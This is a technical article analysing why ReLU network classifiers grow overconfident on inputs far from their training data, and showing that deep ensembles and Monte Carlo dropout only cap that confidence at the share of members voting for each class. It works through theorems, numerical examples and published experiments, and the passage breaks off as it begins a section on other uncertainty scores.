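# Whether deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout cure the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data

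## Overconfidence far from the data, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. Users would like low confidence on inputs unlike the training data, so that they can pass those cases to a person or collect more data. In many networks, however, the probability of one class climbs towards 1 as an input moves further from the training data, even if the input belongs to none of the classes. This overconfidence arises in networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common component in deep learning. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two popular methods that average the outputs of several networks, and many practitioners use them in the hope that the average will be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

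An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different source than the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, OOD inputs include letters, patches of noise, and digits whose pixel values have been multiplied by a hundred. A letter has much the same range of pixel values as a digit, while the multiplied digit lies far from anything in the training set. The mathematics below describes inputs of this distant kind.

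### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The classifier's confidence at x is the largest of the K probabilities, and its minimum is 1/K, when all logits are equal. With two classes whose logits differ by z, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), which rises with the size of the gap, from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.999 at 7.

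The hidden layers determine how the gap changes from one input to another. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive, passing z through unchanged, and off when z is negative. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

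With one hidden layer the algebra is short. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ those of the output layer, and D a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a, with V = W₂DW₁ and a = W₂Db₁ + b₂.

A deeper network has one such matrix D per hidden layer, and the result has the same form. V and a stay fixed until some unit switches. A region is the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern. N hidden units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is the intersection of N half-spaces, one per unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function that is affine on each of finitely many such regions is called piecewise affine.

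The piecewise affine description also applies to networks with convolutional or residual layers, skip connections, average pooling or max pooling. It still holds if the network uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero as the plain ReLU does.

### The theorem and its proof

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin along the ray through x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every x, the probability pₖ(αx) of some class k tends to 1 as α grows without bound. The exceptions fill no volume in the input space. The result assumes that the matrix V has no two identical rows in any region.

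The proof first shows that a ray stays in one region beyond some value of α. There are only finitely many regions, so a ray that kept changing regions forever would have to return to one it had already left. But the regions are convex, so if two points of the ray lie in a region, every point between them does too, and the ray cannot return to a region it has left.

In that last region V and a are constant, so the vector of logits is αVx + a. Write vₖ for the k-th row of V and sₖ = vₖ·x for its product with x. The logit of class k along the ray is then

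fₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ,

a straight line in α with slope sₖ and intercept aₖ. The K logits are K straight lines, and sooner or later the steepest one lies above all the others, whatever the intercepts. Two slopes are equal only if (vₖ − vⱼ)·x = 0. Since the rows differ, the inputs satisfying this equation form a flat surface with no volume, which is where the "almost" in the theorem comes from.

Let k be the class with the steepest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(fₖ) gives

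pₖ(αx) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−α(sₖ − sⱼ) + aⱼ − aₖ)],

where the sum runs over all classes j other than k. Every difference sₖ − sⱼ is positive, so every term of the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. The approach is exponential in α, at a rate set by the gap between the steepest slope and its closest rival.

For example, a network with three classes might have logits 0.8α, 0.5α + 2 and −0.2α + 1 in the ray's last region. At α = 1 the second class is the most likely, with probability 0.73. At α = 10 the first class is the most likely, also with probability 0.73, and at α = 30 its probability is above 0.999. The class that the network predicts far along the ray can therefore differ from the one it predicts for the original input.

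The argument does not depend on the training data. Training sets the weights to fit the network near the data, and the slopes far away are a by-product of that fit. More data of the same kind would change which class has the largest slope along a given ray, but one class would still have the largest. The argument also holds for rays from any other starting point, because each one ends in a single region where the same comparison of slopes applies.

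### Conditions and limits

If two rows of V were identical, the logits of two classes would change at the same rate along every ray in that region. If those two logits also grew fastest, the gap between them would stay constant and neither probability would approach 1. In the extreme case, every unit of some hidden layer is off throughout the region, so V is zero and the logits stay constant however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. They also point out that identical rows invalidate the conclusion only in the region where they occur. To avoid the theorem's conclusion in general, a network would need identical rows in every region that extends to infinity, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce that in training.

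Temperature scaling makes the softmax less sharp but does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. It divides all logits by a fixed number T, usually chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches the rate of correct predictions. This also divides every slope by T, so the steepest slope remains the steepest and confidence still tends to 1, but further along the ray. In the three-class example, confidence passes 99.9% at α ≈ 30 without scaling and at α ≈ 237 with T = 10. Only a temperature that rose with distance from the data could keep confidence low, and choosing it would require a separate measure of distance. Rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help either, because inputs far from the data have high confidence.

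The theorem also requires that α can keep growing. Digital images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so a ray leaves this range after a finite distance, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to such images. To test whether a similar effect occurs within the range, they scaled up random noise images until a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence, then projected the results back into the range. On four standard image collections, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the projected images still received more than 95% confidence. This evidence covers only networks trained on those collections and one way of making inputs, so it does not guarantee the same result for images in general.

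Other kinds of data are not confined to such a box. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study classifiers that predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The scan's features stay in a familiar range while the date keeps increasing, so they extend the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow. The fixed coordinates contribute a constant to every unit of the first layer, and folding that constant into the biases leaves a smaller ReLU network whose whole input grows. The condition on V then applies to this smaller network, so the classes must have different slopes in the growing coordinates, not just elsewhere in V. In their example, doctors scanned a patient between 2005 and 2008 and want a prediction for 2025. On both synthetic and real data, they found that predictions could reach their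 limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the patient's recorded history.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem is about ReLU and does not automatically carry over to smooth functions such as GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU that many recent networks use. When they measured a trained network, its output diverged from the target on both sides, even though the shape of a single GELU unit suggests that the network would level off on one side. A single unit grows linearly in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

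Classifiers of a different design show that high confidence at a distance is no law of classification. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds each logit from bumps centred on the training points:

fₖ(x) = Σ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the sum runs over the training points xₗ, the cₖₗ are learned weights and γ sets the width of the bumps. Far from all training points every bump has died away, all logits are close to zero, and each class gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this with an explicit distance beyond which every probability lies within any chosen margin of 1/K. ReLU units have no such built-in decay: if a unit is on in the last region of a ray, its output grows or stays constant from there on. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* therefore takes another route and couples the classifier to a second network that separates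 normal inputs from OOD inputs; its combined confidence provably falls with distance. Averaging methods leave the architecture alone and look for the missing caution in the differences between networks.

### What averaging was meant to add

The case for averaging rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 remains ambiguous however many other digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A digit classifier faces this kind when given a photograph of a dog. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the distinction is a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data, since the same variation can count as either kind depending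 on the model and the features chosen.

A single trained network has one set of weights and therefore represents one function. Many other functions would fit the training data about as well but may differ greatly where there are no data, and the network's output does not reflect these alternatives. Several such functions would agree near the data, because they all fit the training data there, but might disagree elsewhere. If they did, averaging their predicted probabilities would lower the confidence far from the data while keeping it high nearby.

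Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, made this argument with a sketch of a two-class problem. At a point far from the training data, passing a single function through the softmax gives one class a probability of 1. Passing a spread of plausible functions through the softmax instead gives a result that reflects the uncertainty about which function is right. They proposed using dropout to sample such functions, which takes little extra computation.

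Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a technique engineers already used to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. Each training pass draws a random mask of zeros and ones over the network's units and switches off the units marked zero. All the passes adjust the same set of weights. In ordinary use, the trained network runs without masks, with all its units on and its weights rescaled to compensate. The rescaled network is a ReLU network with fixed weights, so the theorem applies to it directly.

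Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks at test time. For a given input, the user

1. draws T random masks in the same way as during training;
2. runs the network once under each mask, which gives T sets of class probabilities;
3. averages the T sets, and uses their spread as a further sign of uncertainty.

The trained weights stay fixed between passes, and only the random dropout masks change. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, and the T passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for some of their plots and found that 10 could give a reasonable estimate. They justified the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages predictions over all possible weights in proportion to how plausible they are given the data.

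Their best-known illustration uses a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had dropout only before its last fully connected layer, with each unit there switched off half of the time. They rotated an image of the digit 1 to produce 12 images and ran 100 passes on each. The predicted class was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the middle images, the logits of different classes overlapped from pass to pass, and the probability of the predicted class ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. A single pass could have predicted 5 with high confidence, but the spread across passes indicated that a human should label the image. However, the rotated digits' pixel values stay within the valid range for images, so the experiment shows that passes can disagree on unusual inputs but doesn't test inputs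 far from the training data.

In a regression experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and had them predict values beyond the period the data covered. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of a ReLU network's predictions kept growing with distance from the data, while that of a network with tanh, a saturating activation function, stayed bounded. The growing spread is encouraging for regression. In a classifier, however, the logits also grow with distance, which pushes the softmax towards higher confidence and works against the effect of the spread.

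### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead viewed Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, since each mask defines a smaller network inside the large one. They abandoned the Bayesian justification and asked how well an ensemble would do if its members shared no weights.

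A deep ensemble consists of M networks of the same architecture, with M = 5 as the recommended default. Each starts from its own random weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. Each trains on the full training set and minimises an ordinary loss such as the cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct class. At test time all M networks process the input, and the ensemble outputs the plain average of their probabilities:

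p(y | x) = (1/M) [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)].

All the randomness therefore comes from the starting weights and the order of the data, so a trained ensemble gives the same answer to the same input every time. The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This step helped on some datasets and made little difference on others.

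The authors also tried bagging, the classical way to make the members of an ensemble differ. Each member trains on a random resample of the data, which on average contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made their results worse. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples gave enough variety for good performance in their tests, while letting every network train on the full dataset.

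It matters that the ensemble averages probabilities rather than logits. An average of piecewise affine functions is also piecewise affine, with finitely many convex regions. If the ensemble averaged logits before applying the softmax, it would therefore be equivalent to one large ReLU network, and its confidence would tend to 1 along almost every ray under the same condition on slopes. Averaging after the softmax breaks this structure, because the averaged probabilities no longer come from a single set of affine logits.

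Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted a network trained on one dataset to give high uncertainty on a completely different one, because such inputs would lie far from the training data. In their account, training on a suitable loss captures ambiguity in the labels, and the ensemble adds uncertainty about which model is right. They acknowledged that it was not obvious when or why an ensemble of networks should give good uncertainty estimates, and that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee when the data change.

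Early experiments suggested that deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout could reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained on the MNIST digits were tested on images of letters from NotMNIST. As the ensemble grew, its average probabilities on the letters became more evenly spread over the ten digits. Monte Carlo dropout improved more slowly and still gave confident predictions for some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. But the letter images have the same size and range of pixel values as the digit images, so the result concerns unfamiliar shapes more than distance from the training data.

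Both methods were proposed before the theorem of Hein and colleagues, and hopes for them persisted after it. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) still count warnings about OOD data among the main selling points of such methods. With two classes, users expect a probability near 0.5 on OOD data. In their tests on synthetic data, neither an ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of training data.

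The theorem applies to every member of a deep ensemble, because each is a ReLU network. It also applies to a network with a fixed dropout mask, which is a smaller ReLU network, unless the mask produces identical rows in V, for instance by switching off an entire layer. *Know Your Limits* (2020) puts the same fact in terms of predictions by saying that the output of a ReLU classifier converges to a fixed value as an input moves to the extremes of the feature space. Far along almost any ray, each ensemble member or masked network therefore puts nearly all its probability on a single class. This raises the question of whether the average of their predictions can stay uncertain when each network is certain.

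## What averaging does to confidence along a ray

Along the ray αx through an input x, each of the M members has its own regions, so the members enter their last regions at different values of α. Beyond the largest of these values, the logits of all M members are straight lines in α. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, as α grows, each member's probability tends to 1 for one class, called the member's vote on the ray, and to 0 for all the others.

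The average of M quantities tends to the average of their limits, so the averaged probability satisfies

p(class k | αx) → (number of members that vote for k) / M as α → ∞.

The right-hand side is the vote share of class k. The ensemble's confidence tends to the largest vote share, so it tends to 1 only if every member votes for the same class. For each member, the theorem excludes a set of inputs with zero volume. The union of these M sets also has zero volume, so the vote-share limit holds for almost every x.

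With five members, the limiting confidence must be a multiple of 0.2. In a two-class problem it is 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It cannot be 0.5, which would indicate complete ignorance, because five votes cannot split evenly. With ten classes, the lowest possible limit is 0.2, since five members can vote for at most five different classes. Reaching the ideal value of 1/K requires an even vote across all K classes, which is possible only if the number of members, M, is a multiple of K.

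For Monte Carlo dropout, the members are the T masked networks, so the average confidence in a class along the ray approaches the share of masks under which that class wins. As T grows, this share approaches the probability that a random mask makes the class win, which does not depend on T. A mask that switches off a whole layer contributes fixed probabilities instead of a vote, but such a mask almost never occurs in a wide layer.

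The limit depends only on which class each member predicts, not on how steeply that class's logit grows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that its theory of ensembles covers averages of the members' top-class predictions, whereas deep ensembles typically average softmax probabilities. This difference matters near the data, but the two averages coincide far along a ray.

### A two-class example with five members

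In a two-class problem, member m has the logit gap zₘ = αsₘ + aₘ along the ray, with slope sₘ and intercept aₘ. It gives class 1 the probability σ(zₘ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A positive slope is a vote for class 1 and a negative slope a vote for class 2. Suppose five members have slopes 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 and zero intercepts. Their probabilities for class 1 are as follows.

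| | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member with slope 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Member with slope 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Member with slope 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Member with slope 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Member with slope −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Softmax of the averaged logits | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

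The one ensemble member that predicts a different class keeps the averaged confidence from exceeding 0.80, however far the input moves. But the confidence still rises with distance, from 0.57 to 0.80, when a user would want it to fall.

The averaged confidence can also fall towards the same limit, because the intercepts affect only how it approaches that limit. If every intercept is 3 instead of 0, all five members favour class 1 at small α, as they might near the training data. The averaged confidence is then 0.96 at α = 1, 0.85 at α = 10 and 0.80 at α = 30.

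In both cases the ensemble is less confident than its members are on average. For any input and any number of classes, the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the mean of its members' confidences, because each member gives the ensemble's top class no more probability than it gives its own. At α = 10 in the table, the members' mean confidence is 0.96 and the ensemble's is 0.77. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports the same effect on ordinary test data. Averaging the probabilities of 30 networks made predictions consistently less confident on three datasets, and Monte Carlo dropout also gave less confident predictions than individual networks. Lowering confidence improves calibration if the members are overconfident, but harms it if they are well calibrated or underconfident.

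Training each member to have low confidence on noise does not remove the limit. Hein and colleagues trained some networks this way, and scaling the input could still bring them to 99.9% confidence, although it took a larger factor than with ordinary networks. An ensemble of such networks would therefore still reach its vote shares, but farther along the ray.

### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

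The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the logits before applying the softmax. The averaged gap is still linear in α, with the mean slope (here 0.28) and the mean intercept, so the ensemble behaves like a single ReLU network. Its confidence reaches 0.94 at α = 10 and 0.9998 at α = 30. It approaches 1 as it would if all five networks agreed, even though one favors the other class.

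*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out that adding the logits of two models is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Similarly, averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Multiplying the members' probabilities also multiplies their odds. The dissenting member divides the odds of class 1 by exp(0.4α), but the other four multiply them by exp(1.8α), so the odds still grow exponentially.

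When logits are averaged, a single member with a steep slope can reverse the prediction of all the others. If four members have slope 0.1 and the fifth has slope −0.9, the mean slope is −0.1. The averaged logits then predict class 2 with a confidence that tends to 1, although four of the five members predict class 1. The averaged probabilities predict class 1 with a confidence that tends to 0.80.

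Logit averaging can still be more accurate on realistic inputs. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares the two rules for ensembles that combine networks trained on different kinds of input, using CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech with sound and video. Logit averaging had the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging had the lowest, but came closer after calibrating each kind of network with its own temperature. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, the accuracies of the different rules on ordinary test data were too close to separate. A developer may well prefer logit averaging for realistic inputs, but has to average probabilities for the ensemble's disagreement to limit its confidence far from the data.

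### Many members with Gaussian slopes

A formula for the limit is possible if the slopes follow a known distribution. Suppose that a two-class ensemble has very many members, and that their slopes along a given ray follow a Gaussian distribution with mean s̄ and standard deviation τ. Each member's probability for class 1 tends to 1 if its slope is positive and to 0 if its slope is negative. Since probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, the average over all members tends to the average of these limits, which is the proportion of positive slopes:

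P(s > 0) = Φ(s̄/τ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio r = s̄/τ is the slope ratio. If it is negative, class 2 wins, so the confidence tends to Φ(|r|) in either case.

The five slopes in the example have mean 0.28 and standard deviation 0.40, so their slope ratio is 0.7. A very large ensemble with Gaussian slopes of the same mean and standard deviation would have a limiting confidence of 0.76, close to the five-member ensemble's 0.80.

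A real ensemble has few members, so its vote share is a rough estimate of the proportion in the larger population. If five members are drawn independently, the probability that they all vote the same way is q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵, with q = Φ(|r|). The last column of the table gives this probability. The third column gives the logistic approximation to the limit, σ(√(8/π)|r|), which appears in published theorems.

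| Slope ratio, ignoring sign | Limiting confidence, many members | Logistic approximation | Chance that five members are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 99% |

Even if the slopes are equally likely to be negative or positive, in about one ensemble in sixteen they all have the same sign by chance, and the ensemble becomes fully confident along the ray. At a slope ratio of 1, where the mean slope equals the spread, this happens in more than two ensembles in five. At a slope ratio of 2, even an ensemble with unlimited members retains hardly any useful uncertainty.

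### The theorems for Gaussian weights

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved limits of this kind for two-class networks with Gaussian distributions over their weights. They mainly used the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the weights of a trained network and derives its spread from the curvature of the loss around those weights. Each draw from the Gaussian gives one member, and the prediction averages over all possible draws.

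The simplest version keeps the hidden layers fixed and randomises only the last layer. The hidden layers compute a vector of features φ(x), and the logit gap is w·φ(x), where the weights w have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. In the last region of the ray, φ(αx) = αUx + c for a fixed matrix U and vector c. The slope of a draw is therefore w·Ux, which follows a Gaussian distribution with

mean s̄ = μ·Ux and variance τ² = (Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux).

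The argument for Gaussian slopes applies directly and gives the limit Φ(|s̄|/τ). Kristiadi and colleagues arrive at it through a standard approximation for the average of a logistic function over a Gaussian:

average probability ≈ σ(mean / √(1 + (π/8) × variance)).

Without intercepts, the mean of the gap at distance α is αs̄ and its variance is α²τ². The expression inside σ becomes

αs̄ / √(1 + (π/8)α²τ²) → √(8/π) · s̄/τ.

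This is the logistic approximation in the table. It differs slightly from Φ(|r|) because the last step of the derivation replaces Φ with a logistic curve of similar shape.

The theorem as stated gives a bound that is the same for all inputs. The limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λₘᵢₙ)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λₘᵢₙ the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Any positive λₘᵢₙ makes the bound less than 1. But the bound combines the largest possible mean slope with the smallest possible spread, and one tightly determined direction in weight space is enough to make it nearly useless. For instance, if ‖μ‖ = 2 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the bound differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴. The actual limit along a particular ray may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

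A second theorem covers the case where all the weights are random. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the mean weights, which again makes the logit gap Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation that grow linearly along the ray. The bound has the same form, with an extra factor for how strongly the weights affect the slope. The expansion uses the linear regions of the network with mean weights, but each draw has its own regions. The vote-share argument doesn't need the expansion, because each draw is a ReLU network whatever the distribution of its weights. Along the ray, the average tends to the probability that a draw has a positive slope, and the Gaussian assumption is needed only to give a formula for that probability.

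The argument also covers more than two classes, a case to which Kristiadi and colleagues found it difficult to extend their analysis. Along the ray, the averaged probability of class k tends to the probability that a random draw gives class k the largest slope. If the slopes of all K classes are independent and identically distributed, this limit is 1/K.

A Gaussian over the weights has two further advantages over an ordinary ensemble. Under the approximation, the predicted class changes exactly where the mean network's logit changes sign, so the method preserves the trained network's accuracy. A deep ensemble lacks this property because most of its members can disagree with the mean logit. The user can also widen the Gaussian by assuming a larger prior variance, which treats weights further from zero as more plausible before training. This lowers confidence far from the training data, but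 also on ordinary inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by requiring high confidence on validation data and low confidence on noise. The standard recipe for deep ensembles has no comparable setting, so the spread of the slopes depends on how training turns out.

### Why distance does not lower the limit

Confidence levels off along the ray because the mean logit gap and the spread of the gaps grow at the same rate. Moving ten times further out multiplies both by ten. The share of members on the wrong side of zero stays the same, while each member's confidence in its own prediction increases. If the networks have no biases, the approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues rises steadily towards its limit, as the confidence in the five-member example does.

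In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig concede that their earlier bound can be loose and that such networks can remain overconfident. They trace the problem to the finite number of ReLU units. Once a ray has entered its last region, no further unit switches on, so the standard deviation of the logits can grow no faster than linearly. Their remedy adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units, which switch on one after another as the input moves outwards. Along an input axis, the variance of this function grows with the cube of the distance:

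variance of the added function = c·α³/3,

with a constant c that the user sets. The function has mean zero, so the mean logits stay the same. Its standard deviation grows like α^1.5 while the mean gap grows like α, so their ratio shrinks like 1/√α. The averaged probability then tends to 1/2 with two classes and, under the same approximations, to 1/K with K classes. Near the data the added variance is very small, so the network keeps its original predictions there.

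No fixed collection of ordinary ReLU networks can reproduce this growth, because every member's logits eventually become linear along the ray. An ensemble's confidence can still reach 1/K on a particular ray if its votes happen to split evenly, but moving farther out does not cause an even split.

### The contrast with regression

In regression, linear growth of the spread is enough to give a warning, because no softmax compresses the disagreement. If the five straight lines in the example were regression predictions instead of logits, their standard deviation would be 0.4 at α = 1 and 12 at α = 30. Every sufficiently distant input on the ray would exceed any fixed threshold a user set on the standard deviation.

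The case of linear models shows where this growth comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 inputs and only 20 training examples. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions, each model keeps its random starting weights. The variance of the predictions at an input x is therefore

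ν²‖Px‖²,

where ν is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in the directions missing from the training data. Measured variances matched this formula with a median relative error of 1.9%, over a range in which the largest ν was about 300 times the smallest. Scaling x by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. But an input made up entirely of directions present in the training data produces no disagreement at any distance, so even in regression distance alone is not sufficient. The amount of disagreement also depends on ν, and it matched the exact Bayesian answer at only one value of ν.

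A classifier applies the softmax before it averages, which removes most of this information. Logit gaps of 12 and 1,200 give practically the same probability, so the average reflects which class each member favors but not by how much. In the five-member example, the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for class 1 tends to √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and no split of the votes could raise it above 0.5.

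### A proof that uncertainty scores level off

*Know Your Limits*, by Dennis Ulmer and Giovanni Cinà, extends the analysis from confidence to other measures of uncertainty. Their main theorem starts from an input x and scales one coordinate, say the d-th, while holding the others fixed. In a hospital database this might mean a single laboratory value that moves further and further outside its usual range. By the argument from finitely many convex regions, each member ends up in one last region, with its own matrix V. The theorem assumes that none of these matrices has a zero entry, so that every logit keeps rising or keeps falling as the coordinate grows. It concludes that four scores converge to fixed values:

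- the highest class probability;
- the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over classes;
- predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probability is spread over the classes;
- mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree.

The theorem proves that each score approaches a fixed value for single networks, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but it doesn't establish whether that value indicates high or low uncertainty. An ensemble's confidence could settle at 0.6 or at 1. If confidence on normal inputs is usually above 0.95, a threshold at 0.9 would reject the inputs at 0.6. A score that levels off can therefore still detect unfamiliar inputs, as long as it differs between them and normal inputs.

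Convergence alone therefore does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. That conclusion also rests on the paper's experiments and on earlier studies in which the methods failed. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the fixed level depends on disagreement among the members, but they acknowledge that its relation to the members' diversity remains to be explored. For confidence, the vote-share limit gives this relation exactly.

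### Tied classes and the condition on V

The proof works with gradients. It argues that if a logit tends to plus or minus infinity, small changes in the input eventually stop affecting the class probabilities, so the gradient of each probability tends to zero. This step fails if two classes share the steepest slope. Take a network with two inputs and two classes whose logits in the last region are

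f₁ = x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The matrix V has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no zero entry, so the theorem's assumption holds. If we start at the point (1, 1) and scale the first coordinate by α, the logits are α + 1 and α − 1. Both tend to infinity, but the gap between them is always 2, so the confidence stays at 0.88. The gradient does not vanish, since the probability of the first class still changes with x₂ at a rate of 0.21. The claim about gradients is therefore false as stated. The main theorem does not exclude ties, although the paper does exclude them in a separate result, which shows that a single network puts all its probability on one class.

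The theorem's conclusion still holds, because a softmax of straight lines always converges. If one class has the largest slope, its probability tends to 1. If several classes tie for the largest slope, they split the probability according to their intercepts, and the probability of every other class tends to 0. Each member's probabilities therefore converge, and so does any score that depends continuously on them, including all four in the theorem.

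This direct argument also proves convergence, which a gradient tending to zero does not prove by itself. The function sin(log α), for example, becomes ever flatter as α grows but keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. The argument also doesn't need the assumption about zero entries. Logits of α and 0 come from a matrix with a zero entry, yet the first class's confidence still tends to 1. The relevant condition for the gradient to vanish is that one class's logit has a strictly larger slope than every other.

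### The half-moons experiment

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on half-moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained small ReLU networks on 500 points and mapped the uncertainty and the size of its gradient over the surrounding plane. They compared models including a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

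For the single network, large areas of constant high confidence extended outwards from the data, with a gradient close to zero. But in a band along the decision boundary, the line where the two classes are equally likely, the network remained uncertain and the gradient stayed large, even far from the data. The paper's theorem covers only movement parallel to one of the axes, so unless the boundary also runs parallel to that axis, the input eventually leaves the band and enters an area of constant confidence.

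They describe a boundary parallel to the axis as a case in which V has zero entries. With one logit per class, such a boundary strictly implies that the two classes have equal entries for that coordinate, which need not be zero, as in the counterexample above. In the map of a single network, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix with a zero entry, all of them in one region at the top right. This percentage therefore does not measure how often classes tie.

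The averaged models also had large areas of constant uncertainty, but the uncertain band along the boundary was wider for the ensemble and wider still for the anchored ensemble. With mutual information as the score, Monte Carlo dropout produced a strip of low uncertainty that ran well beyond the training data. This strip was weaker for the ensemble and almost absent for the anchored ensemble. The stated colour scale on the mutual information maps runs from 4 to 5, but mutual information with two classes cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The maps can therefore show where the plotted score was higher or lower, but not how large the disagreement was.

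The vote-share limit explains the wider band. Far from the data, each member's decision boundary runs outwards as a straight line in a slightly different direction, so the boundaries fan out and divide the distant plane into sectors. Within a sector every member's vote is fixed, and crossing a boundary changes one vote. With five members, the limiting confidence in successive sectors across the fan is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The half-moons boundary leaves the data at two ends, so there are two fans. If each spans 20 degrees, the members disagree over 40 of the 360 degrees around the data, and the ensemble's confidence tends to 1 in the remaining 320.

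## Entropy, mutual information and variance as uncertainty scores

Confidence is the largest probability in the averaged prediction. In a two-class problem, a confidence of 0.5 can mean that every member is undecided, or that half are certain of one class and half of the other. Several other scores use the members' individual probabilities to distinguish these cases.

### Four scores from the same probabilities

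Write pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives class k, and p̄ₖ for the average of these probabilities over the M members. The entropy of a set of class probabilities measures how evenly they spread over the K classes:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

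Four scores follow from the members' predictions:

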